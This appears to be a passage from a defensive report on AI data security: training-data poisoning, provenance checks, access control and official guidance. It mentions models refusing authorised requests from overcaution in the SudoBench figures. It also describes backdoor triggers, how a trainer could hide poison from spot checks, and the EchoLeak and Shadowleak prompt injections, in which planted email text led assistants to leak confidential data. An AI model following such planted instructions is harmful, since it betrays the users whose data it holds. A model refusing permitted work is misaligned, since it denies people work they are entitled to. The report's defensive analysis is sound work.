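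The surveys do agree with the individual cases about how attackers get in. ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop* reports that supply chain compromise was the most common cause of AI security incidents in the 2025 edition. In the 2026 edition, about one in five affected companies traced the entry point to a compromised programming interface, a connected application or a badly configured cloud service. Joos adds that it made almost no difference whether a company used an open-source or a proprietary model. This would be expected if attackers mostly bypass the model. The survey period ended before the attacks on LiteLLM but includes the Drift theft, which may account for some of these incidents.

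### Whether poisoning is rare or hidden

These reports mostly describe theft and unauthorised access. They contain no confirmed case of tampering with training data, or of serious harm from it. Attackers did tamper with software in both LiteLLM attacks, because they had to alter it before they could steal anything.

One explanation is that poisoning really is rare because theft pays better. The October attacker was trying out stolen accounts within hours, and the gang in the Mercor case could put the stolen files up for auction straight away. Someone who poisons training data has to wait for a developer to collect the data, train a model and release it, and then find a way to profit. This probably explains the behaviour of ordinary criminals, but it applies much less to a government or a competitor, which may want a model to misbehave and be willing to wait.

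Poisoning is also much harder to notice. An extortionist has to tell the victim about the theft to get paid, while a poisoner succeeds only if nobody finds out. The clearest cases of planted data come from people who wanted attention, such as Weckert with his handcart of phones and the activists who announce their plans online. People found the malicious LiteLLM versions within hours, but they could compare them with the project's genuine code, and the malware sent stolen data to a strange address. A false web page has no correct version to compare it with, and it does nothing suspicious before an AI system reads it.

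The absence of known poisonings would prove little. If each poisoning has a chance p of becoming public, the chance that n of them all stay secret is (1 − p)ⁿ, assuming the cases are independent. If p is 50%, five poisonings have only a 3% chance of all staying secret, but if p is 1%, even 300 have a 5% chance. Nobody knows the value of p, but experiments with backdoored models, which scored normally on standard tests, suggest that it is low.

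Reporting rules widen the gap. ANAO, Australia's national audit office, cites figures from the country's privacy regulator showing that businesses and government agencies reported 1,113 breaches of personal information in 2024, up from 893 in 2023. A poisoned dataset containing no personal information would not add to the count, however much damage it did. The Medicare and wiki incidents also involved no known loss of personal data. The public learned of the Medicare incident after three months and of the wiki incident from journalists.

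The Mercor breach shows how data poisoning could go unnoticed even during an investigation. Intruders who can copy a supplier's training data may also be able to change it, depending on what their stolen credentials allow. Public accounts of the breach cover only what the thieves took, and nobody has reported that they altered anything. To rule out tampering, Mercor's customers would need to compare the data they received with a copy or checksum made before 24 March, if anyone kept one.

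## Tests of methods for tracing and verifying training data

Most methods for tracing training data start from a fingerprint of the data, such as the checksums that Mercor's customers would need. Some add a signature, a public log or a record of the training run, and the most ambitious add a mathematical proof that the training matched the developer's description.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns data of any length into a short code, called a hash, that works as a fingerprint. With the hash functions in common use, nobody knows a practical way to produce two different files with the same hash. A developer could hash a whole dataset at once, but a hash tree makes it easier to find out what has changed. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) describes how a program builds the tree by hashing each record separately, then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until only one hash,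 the root, remains.

In this example, a road sensor records four speeds. Each record is the time followed by the speed, and its hash is the remainder after division by 97, which keeps the arithmetic small. The combined hash of two hashes is the remainder after writing one after the other and dividing by 97 again. The table shows what happens when someone changes the third speed from 50 to 30 km/h.

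| | Original data | Altered data |
|---|---|---|
| 08:01, 48 km/h | 80148 → 26 | 80148 → 26 |
| 08:02, 52 km/h | 80252 → 33 | 80252 → 33 |
| 08:03, 50 km/h (altered to 30) | 80350 → 34 | 80330 → 14 |
| 08:04, 45 km/h | 80445 → 32 | 80445 → 32 |
| First pair | 2633 → 14 | 2633 → 14 |
| Second pair | 3432 → 37 | 1432 → 74 |
| Root | 1437 → 79 | 1474 → 19 |

A city that kept only the root, 79, would know that something had changed. If it kept the whole tree, it could also find the altered record. The first pair's hash is still 14, so the change must be in the second pair, where only the third record's hash differs. Finding one altered record among a million this way takes about 20 steps.

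The toy function is far too weak for real use, because it gives 47 km/h at 08:04 the same hash as 50 km/h at 08:03. It has only 97 possible values, while SHA-256, a common hash function, has 2²⁵⁶.

A hash doesn't help if the attacker can replace it along with the data. The supplier therefore signs the root with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this data, but that person may not be the supplier. The malicious LiteLLM release in October went out through the project's own release process, so any signature it added would have been valid.

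Hashing a model takes much longer than signing it. Gan and Ghodsi report that signing took about 9 milliseconds, while hashing GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor. At that rate, hashing a trillion-parameter model would take about four and a half hours. But many processors can share the work of a hash tree, and Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, hashed models up to 269 times as fast on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip used for most AI training. On a GPU, checking a dataset took up 13% of the time needed to load and prepare 50,000 small photographs and 5% of the time for 40,000 short texts. On an ordinary processor, the shares were 41% and 76%.

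Sentry can't finish checking a dataset, though, until the model has trained on all of it once. It adds up the records' hashes as the training program reads them, so shuffling the records does no harm, and then compares the total with the signed one. An image's hash also seems to cover only the picture, not its label. If so, an attacker could flip the labels without changing the total. Flipping labels did the most damage in Wulnye and colleagues' tests on device data.

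Hash checks can be too strict for web data. They would detect a picture that had been swapped on an expired domain, but they would also reject one that a website had only recompressed.

### Append-only logs

A signature alone doesn't prove when someone made it, so a thief with a stolen key could sign an altered dataset and pass it off as the original. An append-only log makes this much harder. It is a public list of signed hashes that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. The log is a hash tree, so anyone who saved last month's root can check that today's tree still contains all of last month's entries. Sigstore, a system that developers use to sign software, includes such a log.

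If Mercor had logged each dataset's root hash on delivery, the entries would now show that those hashes existed before the break-in. This would also work for private datasets, because the log needs only the hashes.

A thief with a stolen key can still add entries to a log, but the entries will be visible. That helps only if the key's owner watches for signatures they didn't make. Outsiders also have to save the log's roots and compare them, or the operator could show different versions to different customers without being caught.

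### Attestations for models

An attestation can link a dataset to a particular model, which a signature on the dataset doesn't do. In-toto is an attestation format that began in software security. An in-toto statement lists the hashes of the files it covers and includes claims about how they were produced. Sigstore ties the statement's signature to the developer's login identity.

Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose that a statement about a training run should cover the data, code, software environment, training settings, hardware, the run's times and the hash of the finished model. Because the statement includes the hash, a supplier can't attach a good model's statement to a different model. Before a company uses a model, a checking program would verify the claims and then admit, quarantine or block the model. Tan and colleagues plan to measure the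 delay this would cause but have not yet done so. They also accept that such checks can't rule out backdoors.

An ordinary attestation is a statement signed by the trainer, so a verifier has to trust the trainer. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) backs the attestation with trusted hardware. The processor runs the training code in an isolated part of its memory, then uses a key generated there to sign a record of the code, its inputs and its outputs. Each record includes the hash of the records for its inputs, so a verifier can follow the chain from the finished model back to the original data.

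Atlas added less than 8% to the training time in tests that included fine-tuning BERT, an older and fairly small language model. Spoczynski and colleagues call the tests preliminary, and their prototype relies on isolation in Intel CPUs, while GPUs do most of the computation in training large models. Gan and Ghodsi note that Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs offer similar isolation, so this problem may be shrinking. A more lasting problem is that Atlas assumes nobody physically attacks the hardware, even though the company with physical access to it is often the one a customer wants to check.

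Few of these designs have been tested under realistic conditions. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of tools for monitoring, auditing and documenting AI systems. Many of the studies proposed a design or prototype, but fewer evaluated one in realistic production settings.

### Content credentials

The main standard for photographs and video comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Its content credentials are signed statements, attached to a file, about who or what made the file and how it has changed since. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Leica released the first consumer camera in October 2023 that adds them. Adobe builds them into its editing software, and some image generators attach them too.

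Credentials are optional, and screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading a picture remove them, according to the same study. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) also notes that some social media sites remove them during upload. It suggests adding a watermark, a signal hidden in the picture, that points back to the lost credentials.

The loss of provenance credentials during upload is a serious problem for training data because web crawlers usually collect pictures after they have been uploaded. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that a checker would have to treat missing credentials as suspicious to deter people from removing them. A developer who followed that rule would discard a huge number of genuine photographs, including all those taken before the credential standard existed.

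Intact credentials also don't guarantee that content is authentic or unchanged. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) points out that C2PA wasn't designed to determine whether content is authentic. A conforming checker can detect changes to the credentials and to most of the file, but it can miss changes in each file's "exclusion range".

### Signing at the device

*The Birthmark Standard* (2026) proposes that a camera's hardware sign each photograph so that any later changes can be detected. A road sensor could similarly use a key stored in a protected chip to sign each reading, together with the time and a serial number. The companies that relay the reading could still delay or drop it, but the city would notice if they altered it.

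Signing each reading is difficult for cheap sensors because a reading may take only a few bytes, while common elliptic-curve signatures take 64. LoRaWAN, a long-range radio system for low-power sensors, allows only 51 bytes per message at its slowest European settings.

A sensor could instead build a hash tree from a day's readings and sign only the root. That would be fine for training data, but the traffic lights use readings as they arrive, and no reading could be verified until the root was signed at the end of the day. Alternatively, the sensor could use a secret it shares with the city to compute a short code for each reading. But anyone who can check such a code can also forge one, so it wouldn't settle a dispute between the city and its supplier.

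Many old devices also have no protected place to store a key, so someone who opens the device can copy it. Others can't switch to a new signature method when the old one becomes unsafe.

Replacing older signature schemes has become more urgent. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that AI agents have cut the cost of forging signatures that use old 1024-bit RSA keys, though keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure. In its December statement, NIST (2026) assessed Anthropic's new results on lattice cryptography, which underlies the ML-DSA signature standard, and remained confident in its post-quantum standards, which aim to resist quantum computers. But it urged organisations to adopt those standards faster, which will be hard for small sensors because even the shortest ML-DSA signature takes 2,420 bytes. The 64-byte signatures based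 on 256-bit elliptic curves may not be a safe fallback. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from US government advice that these curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought, though this remains unconfirmed.

### Proofs about the training itself

A zero-knowledge proof lets a trainer show that a computation followed stated rules without revealing the data or the model, and without requiring anyone to trust a chip manufacturer. The trainer first publishes short codes that commit it to the data and the starting model, so it can't swap them later. It then writes each training step as a long list of equations and proves that it knows values that satisfy all of them. The verifier issues random challenges, which a false claim will almost certainly fail.

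These proofs are quick to check but very slow to produce. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one fine-tuning step takes two to four minutes on a data-centre GPU, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. This result covers only a lightweight form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the model. At the same ratio, a month of training would take about 80 years to prove on the same hardware.

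*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports a faster time of 17 to 31 seconds per step, but Xia and colleagues' comparison lists the model's size as not reported. The proofs also cover the data's sources and licences, and can enforce quotas on the data used in training. A quota that capped each supplier's share would help against attacks that depend on the proportion of poisoned data, but much less against backdoors.

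*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lets a trainer prove a model's test scores, which is easier than proving how it was trained. The trainer commits to the finished model before an auditor picks the test texts, so the trainer can't tailor the model to them. The computation needed for the proof doesn't depend on the length of the training, and the main operations took 131 seconds to prove for a model with 13 billion parameters. But the proof doesn't show what data the model learned from, and a backdoored model would pass unless the auditor happened to include the trigger in the texts.

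*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) aims to link a model to an approved, signed dataset without proving every training step. It offers what it describes as a statistical guarantee that the model could not have reached its final state without exposure to that dataset. Even if this guarantee holds, the trainer might also have used other data.

To show that a model did not learn from certain data, the trainer has to account for every training step. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that does this with spot checks instead of full proofs. After each step, the system records short summaries of the model, the training program's internal state and the batch of data, then signs each record and links it to the earlier ones. It also reruns about 1% of the steps, chosen at random. If the declared data don't produce the recorded change in the model, the certificate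 fails.

Suppose a trainer secretly adds poisoned documents in k training steps, and rerunning any of those steps would reveal them. If a verifier reruns a random 1% of all steps, the trainer's chance of escaping detection is 0.99ᵏ, which is about 8% for 250 steps and below 1% for 500. Putting the same documents in only 25 steps would raise the chance to 78%, although Souly and colleagues found that an attack needs more poison when many of the documents share a batch. Checking 10% of steps would lower the 78% to 7% but take more computation. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection of the amounts of poison that earlier attacks needed, which is consistent with this calculation only if the poison is spread over enough steps.

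Each record also includes a hash that lets a verifier search the data for a particular passage. If the records account for every step and the passage appears in none of them, the model didn't train on it. The search finds only exact text, so it can't rule out that the model trained on a paraphrase. The system provides all its guarantees only when the verifier can see the training data.

The biggest weakness is the program that signs the records, because it runs on the trainer's machine. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume that the trainer can't copy or alter it. Attempts to hide secrets in software that an opponent controls have often failed, and cryptographers broke an early and influential design within about two years. A determined cheat might therefore attack the signing program rather than the mathematics.

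The table compares the systems that report costs.

| System | What it establishes | Parameters | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriLoRA, as reviewed by Xia and colleagues | A fine-tuning step followed the rules on the committed data | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds per step |
| Akgül and colleagues | The same, plus sources, licences and quotas | Not reported | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step |
| Liang and colleagues | The model's score on an auditor's texts | 1.1 to 13 billion | 41 to 131 seconds for the main operations |
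| Liu and Sharma | Every step used the declared data, with 1% of steps checked | 0.1 to 2.02 billion | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory |

Liu and Sharma's approach is the only one in the table whose overhead looks low enough for a whole training run. But it detects data that the trainer hid, so if an outsider poisons a dataset and the trainer declares that dataset, the certificate will still be valid.

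### How well public datasets document their sources

All of these methods depend on someone recording where the data came from, and the makers of public datasets often don't. Akgül and colleagues cite the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who found ambiguous or missing information about licences and authorship in widely used collections. In 2023, the group audited more than 1,800 text datasets. Popular hosting sites omitted the licence for more than 70% of them, and more than half of the licences they listed were wrong.

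A missing licence is mainly a legal problem, so these figures don't measure how easily someone could tamper with the data. But a licence is one of the easiest things to record about a dataset, so people who didn't record it probably didn't keep a signed hash of every file either. A developer who adds signatures now can protect such a dataset from later changes, but can't recover its unrecorded history.

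### Signed data can still be false

None of these methods can show that data are true. If the faulty road sensor in the earlier example signed its readings, every later signature, log entry and proof would be valid, but the model would still learn the wrong speeds. Signatures wouldn't have exposed Weckert's 99 phones either. A seller could also sign all the harmless-looking poisoned answers in *Phantom Transfer*.

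A false web page often has no trusted original to compare it with, and its hash shows only that it hasn't changed since the crawler copied it. If a Wikipedia snapshot includes a vandal's edit, for instance, checking the snapshot's hash won't reveal it.

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves a related limit for computations that rely on outside answers, such as those from the web or a physical experiment. In a standard idealised model of hash functions, no zero-knowledge proof system works for all such computations. A system that does is possible if the outside source signs each answer, which is a good argument for signing data at the device. Even then, the proof establishes only what the source answered, which could be wrong.

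Provenance is more useful once someone suspects an attack. Suppose the city's camera model reports an empty road whenever a van with a certain sticker passes, and 16 contractors labelled the training footage. If signed records tie each label to a contractor, the city can retrain the model without the labels from half the contractors and see whether the fault disappears. Four rounds of this are enough to find the contractor responsible, if there is only one. The city can then remove that contractor's labels and keep the rest. Without the records, it might have to throw out all the labels or check them by hand.

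Retraining a large language model four times would be very expensive. But Souly and colleagues found that the same number of poisoned documents worked on models of every size they tried, so investigators might be able to run the search on much smaller models.

Tracing bad data to its source works best when the suspects are few and identifiable, as contractors are. Contractors also have more to lose if a customer can trace bad data back to them. An attacker who posts comments from throwaway accounts on hundreds of websites cannot be traced this way, and the records may show only that the text came from Common Crawl. A list of page addresses and crawl dates would still let the developer find and delete every copy of a poisoned page before the next training run.

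## Tests of access control for AI data

Provenance records can help a city find the contractor who supplied bad labels, but only after a model has been trained on them. Access control acts earlier, by limiting who can change the labels and who can read the footage. Databases have enforced these limits for decades, but they are harder to enforce in AI systems, which combine data from many sources, each with its own permissions, into one model or answer.

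### The Bell–LaPadula and Biba rules

Two models from the 1970s still supply the basic rules. Bell and LaPadula's model protects secrets, and *Parallax* (2026) summarises it as "no read up, no write down". A junior clerk can't read a secret file, and an official who has read it can't copy it into a public one. Biba's model reverses these restrictions to protect integrity, so untrusted data must not influence anything that requires trusted data. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) applies Biba's model to AI agents. When an agent reads untrusted text, its trust level drops to match the text's, and it can no longer authorise important actions.

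Suppose a city's traffic system learns from the secret locations of police cars and from reports that anyone can file in the drivers' app. It also answers the public's questions and controls the traffic lights. Bell and LaPadula's rules would treat the system as being as secret as its most secret source, and would stop it from answering the public because an answer could reveal where the police are. Biba's rules would give it only as much trust as its least trusted source, and would stop it from controlling the lights because a false report could change them.

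Newer designs use labels to control access. FIDES, the system in Microsoft's *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), combines the secrecy and trust labels of everything an agent has read and checks each action against the combined labels. A secrecy label can be a list of permitted readers. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben and Dan may read another, only Ben may read an answer based on both. Adding documents can shorten the list but never lengthen it, and for a model trained on millions of records it could easily be empty. Most practical designs therefore try to keep data with different permissions apart for as long as possible.

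### Permissions in a trained model

A database can check permissions each time someone asks for a record. Training a model turns all the records into adjustments to the same parameters, so no separate record is left to check. In *Permissioned LLMs*, Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025) warn that a company's access controls can "completely break down" if it fine-tunes a model on protected data and then lets people with different rights use it. Since models memorise some of their training text, an employee might extract part of a file that they don't have permission to open.

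One remedy is to train a separate model for each access level, but each model would then have little data to learn from and might perform poorly, as Segal, Shabtai and Elovici point out in *DOMBA*. The number of models can also become too large to manage. If staff can belong to any combination of ten departments, there are 1,023 possible combinations.

DOMBA instead combines the predictions of two models trained on data with different access levels, using an average, such as the harmonic mean, that stays close to the lower of the two probabilities. Suppose one model has memorised a secret project's name and gives it a probability of 90%, while the other was not trained on it and gives it 0.1%. The harmonic mean is about 0.2%, so the name is very unlikely to appear. An ordinary phrase that both models rate as likely stays likely. However, the combined model also withholds the name from people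 who are entitled to it.

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) tested add-on modules at a larger scale in *FlexOlmo*. They started with a model of 7 billion parameters trained on public text. Each data owner then trained an extra module on its own data while the shared parts stayed fixed, and a router learned which modules to use for each token. If a user has no right to a news archive, the operator can leave out the module trained on it, and the remaining parameters contain nothing learned from that archive. Leaving out the news module made the model worse at writing news but had little effect on unrelated tasks.

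The table gives average scores on 24 tasks for a version with modules for mathematics, code and educational text.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public data only | 36.9 |
| FlexOlmo with three added modules | 47.8 |
| Unrestricted training, half the data, same computation | 46.3 |
| Unrestricted training, all the data, twice the computation | 51.5 |

The modules kept about three-quarters of the gain from unrestricted training on all the data. Separation may explain only part of the missing quarter, because the unrestricted model was also trained with twice as much computation. However, a version with three active modules needed 2.5 times as much computation per answer as an ordinary model of the same base size.

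Modules also don't stop people who are allowed to use them from extracting the training data. Shi and colleagues gave models the openings of 10,000 mathematical documents. The public model, after further training on the mathematics data, reproduced 1.6% of the documents almost exactly, compared with 0.7% for FlexOlmo with the mathematics module. A public model not trained on the data reproduced 0.1%, presumably because some of the text was predictable. For sensitive records, Shi and colleagues recommend differentially private training, which has the drawbacks described earlier.

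*Permit* (2026) notes that methods that use separate modules are hard to scale to fine-grained, hierarchical permissions. For example, a hospital could have a module for each ward but could hardly have one for each patient. Permissions that change often are also a problem, because moving one patient's record between modules means retraining both.

### Filtering documents before or after the search

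Data with detailed or changing permissions is easier to protect if it stays out of training and reaches the model through retrieval. The software can then check the permissions on each document when someone asks a question.

Letting the model read everything and relying on it to withhold restricted information works much less well. *Contextual Candour* (2026) tested models that had to adjust how much they disclosed based on the user's role. With the rules in its prompt, a 14-billion-parameter model had a leakage rate of 46.5%. Using the same model to filter its answers reduced the rate to 33.8%, using a stronger model as the filter reduced it to 10.4%, and special training reduced it to 6.3%. Blocking copied text isn't enough either. In *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a filter stopped all copying of 20-token passages, but an attacker who could ask three questions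 still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts.

It is safer to keep forbidden documents away from the model. Suppose a driver asks why the ring road is slow tonight, and the system gives the model three documents. The search ranks the city's files by how closely they match the question:

| Rank | Document | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plan for tonight's police operation on the ring road | Police |
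| 2 | Log of ring road patrols | Police |
| 3 | Notice of ring road repairs | Everyone |
| 4 | Stadium calendar | Everyone |
| 5 | Report of a burst water main | Everyone |

Without a permission check, the model receives both police documents. If the software takes the top three and then removes what the driver may not see, only the repair notice is left. Checking permissions before ranking gives the model the three public documents, including the burst main, which may be the real cause. In a database, the whole search can be a single query:

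```
SELECT title FROM documents
WHERE 'driver' = ANY(permitted_groups)
ORDER BY distance_to_question
LIMIT 3;
```

The query's second line restricts the search to permitted documents, and the last two pick the closest matches. Budigi and Sirigiri (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, tested a similar query on 50,000 documents. Filtering by department and category in the database took a median of 0.46 milliseconds, compared with 1.77 when a program combined results from two tables. They also report that leakage fell from 0.2% to zero, but they simulated the software bugs that caused the leaks, so the 0.2% isn't an estimate of real leakage.

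In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) measured leakage between three invented departments with 100 documents each. In 300 questions, users asked for another department's material. Without a permission check, 98% to 100% of the searches returned at least one forbidden passage, but with the check, none did. The check added about 19 milliseconds, while the hosted model took several seconds to answer. It also withstood 90 attempts at prompt injection, because no wording of the question could make the search return a forbidden document. The questions were designed to retrieve forbidden material, so the rate without a check would be lower in ordinary use.

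Filtering after the search was just as secure in these tests but could lose most of the useful results. Arceo and Narsing's system found 100% of the relevant passages in a collection of 100 passages, 10% in a collection of 1,000 and 0.2% in a collection of 50,000. Each figure is exactly 100 divided by the size of the collection, as if the search had picked 100 passages at random. Real searches should do better because relevant passages tend to rank near the top.

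For *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, Liu (2026) generated 10,000 histories of an assistant that talks to several people and must not repeat one person's secrets to another. Late filtering found the same evidence as early filtering, because the software fetched 20 items at a time and there were never enough distracting items to fill the list. Neither method let a forbidden item reach the model, while unfiltered search let one through in 82% of cases.

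The survey by Liu and colleagues cites a test that seems to contradict this, in which filtering after the search exposed forbidden text in 86.1% of queries. That test probably counted all forbidden text that reached the filter, whether or not it went on to the model. Text that reaches the filter can still leak if the filter has a bug or keeps a log. For this reason, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* rates late filtering as insufficient alone and uses it only as a backup.

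Programmers can also forget a permission check. If 20 tools each query 30 protected tables, there are up to 600 places to leave one out, and *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) points out that none of these omissions would produce an error message. It recommends enforcing permissions in the database, where a tool can't skip them.

### Permissions for agents

Companies usually grant permissions in one of two ways. Role-based access control assigns them by job, so every dispatcher might see police locations. Attribute-based access control also considers the circumstances, so a dispatcher might see only the police cars in their own district, and only during their shift. Attribute-based control is more precise but harder to manage as rules accumulate.

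Both can fail if an agent uses its own powerful account for everyone, because anyone who can talk to the agent then gets the agent's access rights. Security researchers call an agent misused in this way a confused deputy. The usual remedy is to check the rights of the person who made the request as well as the agent's own.

Agents generally use tokens to prove their access rights. The thief in the Drift case used stolen tokens for at least ten days. A token that expired after 15 minutes and opened only one customer's record would have been far less useful, unless the thief had also stolen the means to renew it.

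An agent's permissions should also change with the task. An agent that drafts a referral letter needs to read the patient's record, but it may also have access to a tool that can fax the letter. *MasDrift* (2026) uses this example and tests whether a user's restrictions survive when agents delegate work to each other. A single agent broke the restrictions at a rate of 1% or less on the same tasks, so higher rates in groups of agents would suggest that the handovers cause the problem. One defence passes along a permission that can only become narrower at each handover.

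*From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) trains a main agent to choose permissions for its helpers. In one case about a disputed land boundary, one helper read satellite images, another checked survey measurements and a third read the legal definition. The trained agent gave them narrower access than the untrained one did, and the task still succeeded. Although this is only one case, it shows that an agent can delegate work without giving every helper the whole file.

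Some designs leave access decisions to the model, with uneven results. *SudoBench* (2026) gives models pairs of requests that differ only in whether the user is authorised. The models refused about 5% of unauthorised requests when they had no information about permissions, and about half when they had it. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) found that models could apply a permission rule correctly but often failed to notice that data were restricted before reading them. With a checklist of what to verify first, every model scored between 97.2% and 100% on tasks with restricted data.

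The second result is encouraging, but it depends on someone writing the right checklist in advance. Many of *SudoBench*'s requests came from planted text, which makes the test harder. A program outside the model that checks every request would still be safer, because planted text can't make it skip the check.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a flaw they named EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using an employee's emails and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how an outsider could send an employee an ordinary-looking email that contained hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with confidential documents and follow the instructions. It would then include confidential details in a web request, which the employee's software sent automatically,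 without the employee clicking on anything.

Ordinary read permissions would not have stopped EchoLeak, because Copilot read only what the employee was allowed to read. The leak required all three of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. *Flowsh* (2026) describes a rule that restricts the last of these by letting data leave only if every recipient has the right to read them. A looser version also lets data leave if no untrusted text could have influenced the decision to send them. Both versions would have blocked EchoLeak, because the recipient was an outsider and the instruction came from that outsider's email.

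Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim Security published it on 11 June, and customers didn't have to do anything. Reddy and Gujral call it the first real-world exploit of its kind, but it was a demonstration on a commercial product, and there is no evidence that anyone used it against customers. Matsuoka reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

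Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping outside emails separate from internal documents in the model's input, removing links and images from those emails, and restricting the addresses that the software can contact. However, data can still leave by another route if only one is blocked. Matsuoka describes a similar flaw, Shadowleak, in a version of ChatGPT connected to Gmail. The data left from OpenAI's systems, so a company monitoring its own computers might not have detected the leak. That flaw has also been fixed.

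### Who may write

Permission filters work only if the permission labels are correct. Arceo and Narsing assume that nobody can change a document's owner after it enters the collection. If an intruder marked the police plan as public, their filter would pass it to any driver who asked for it. Liu and colleagues' survey cites one retrieval defence that was still vulnerable when 5% to 10% of the labels were randomly wrong, whereas an attacker would choose the labels that mattered most.

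Liu's memory design limits this danger by fixing who can read each item when the assistant stores it. Only the people present in the conversation can see the item later, and only people allowed to see all of a summary's sources can see the summary. The software doesn't store an item if it can't determine who was present. A planted note's text therefore can't make it visible to more people, though it can still mislead those who see it.

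Many studies examine poisoning, but far fewer of them examine who can write to the data. Of the 118 studies of retrieval in the survey, 47 mainly measure the integrity or sourcing of answers and 26 measure access restrictions. Most of the poisoning defences the survey describes look for suspicious documents or limit their influence on the answer. In 39 of the studies, the attacker can already write to the collection, so access control has failed before these defences act.

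Labelling tools deserve the same attention. Suppose 16 contractors label 48,000 frames of the city's street footage. If they share one workspace, a single stolen password exposes every label. Limiting each contractor's write access to their own 3,000 frames cuts the exposure to a sixteenth. Even 3,000 frames may be too many, because backdoors depend on the number of poisoned examples, and about 1,000 were often enough in Pallakonda and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments.

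Double labelling a small sample would help detect false labels. If the city secretly gave 30 of a contractor's 3,000 frames to a second contractor, and 1,000 of the first contractor's labels were false, about ten of the 30 pairs should disagree. The chance that the sample would miss every false label is less than one in 100,000. This works only if access control prevents the contractors from seeing each other's labels and from learning which frames are duplicates. Double labelling wouldn't catch the poisoned examples in *Phantom Transfer*, which contained no obvious errors.

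The training program only needs to read the approved dataset. If it could also write to that dataset, an intruder who controlled the program could change the data it learned from. Following Biba's rule, new labels and drivers' reports could go into a holding area until someone other than their author approved them for the training data.

### The cost in usefulness

Tight access controls could remove the benefit of connecting the data. Tests that count only leaks can't show whether this happens, because a system that refuses every request would get a perfect score. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) therefore pairs each forbidden use of data with a permitted one that the task requires.

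Precise access controls seem to reduce the quality of retrieval very little, and can even improve it. In Liu's experiment, a search that checked permissions first found 97.2% of the evidence that users were entitled to. An unfiltered search found only 67.4%, because forbidden items took places in the results that useful ones could have filled. The test favoured filtering, since the histories deliberately included distracting facts about other people. On three existing sets of questions, all the methods found about the same amount.

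Crude controls block more legitimate access. In Liu's experiment, a system that kept each conversation's memory completely separate found only 74.0% of the evidence, because people couldn't retrieve facts they had heard in another conversation. This supports the objection, but only against controls that ignore what people are entitled to see.

Models that judge permissions themselves sometimes allow requests they should refuse and refuse requests they should allow. In one *SudoBench* test, information about permissions increased the share of authorised requests that models completed from 56.0% to 66.0%, but in another it reduced the share from 57.8% to 49.8%. Some of the failures were due to overcaution, such as refusing a request because it involved personnel data, even though the user had permission. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most cautious model without information about permissions, completing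 31.9% of authorised requests, compared with 60.0% when it had the information.

The strictest designs label everything an agent has read, and *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) warns that these labels can quickly become too restrictive. Reading a single untrusted email could stop an agent from doing anything important for the rest of its task. One solution uses two models. The first reads the untrusted text but has no tools, while the second plans and uses tools without seeing the text. In the city, the planning model could send the stadium's closing time to a motorway sign without reading the stadium's page.

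This is harder when the plan depends on the untrusted text, such as when the agent must read a contractor's notice to choose a diversion. One safeguard is to let the reading model return only a street name from a fixed list. A dishonest contractor could still make the agent choose the wrong street, but couldn't pass a new instruction to the planning model.

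## Laws and official guidance on AI data

Governments recommend most of these controls and have begun to require some of them. Their rules and guidance are good evidence of what officials consider necessary, but not of whether the controls work. The experiments described earlier provide partial evidence of that.

### The joint guidance of May 2025

On 22 May 2025, the NSA, the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on securing AI data. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommended the guidance to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure.

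The NSA (2025) and its partners cover three risks: bad data from the supply chain, malicious changes to data, and data drift. The table groups their ten recommended practices by purpose and compares them with the evidence so far.

| Purpose | Practices | What research supports |
|---|---|---|
| To know where data came from and whether they have changed | Use reliable sources and track provenance; check hashes; sign revisions | These detect later changes but not data that were false from the start |
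| To protect data during use, storage and disposal | Trusted computing environments; encryption; secure storage; secure deletion | These hinder theft and tampering but don't remove poison |
| To limit what people can learn | Classification and access controls; privacy techniques | Permission checks work well in tests; differential privacy costs accuracy |
| To keep up with new threats | Regular risk assessments | Little direct evidence |

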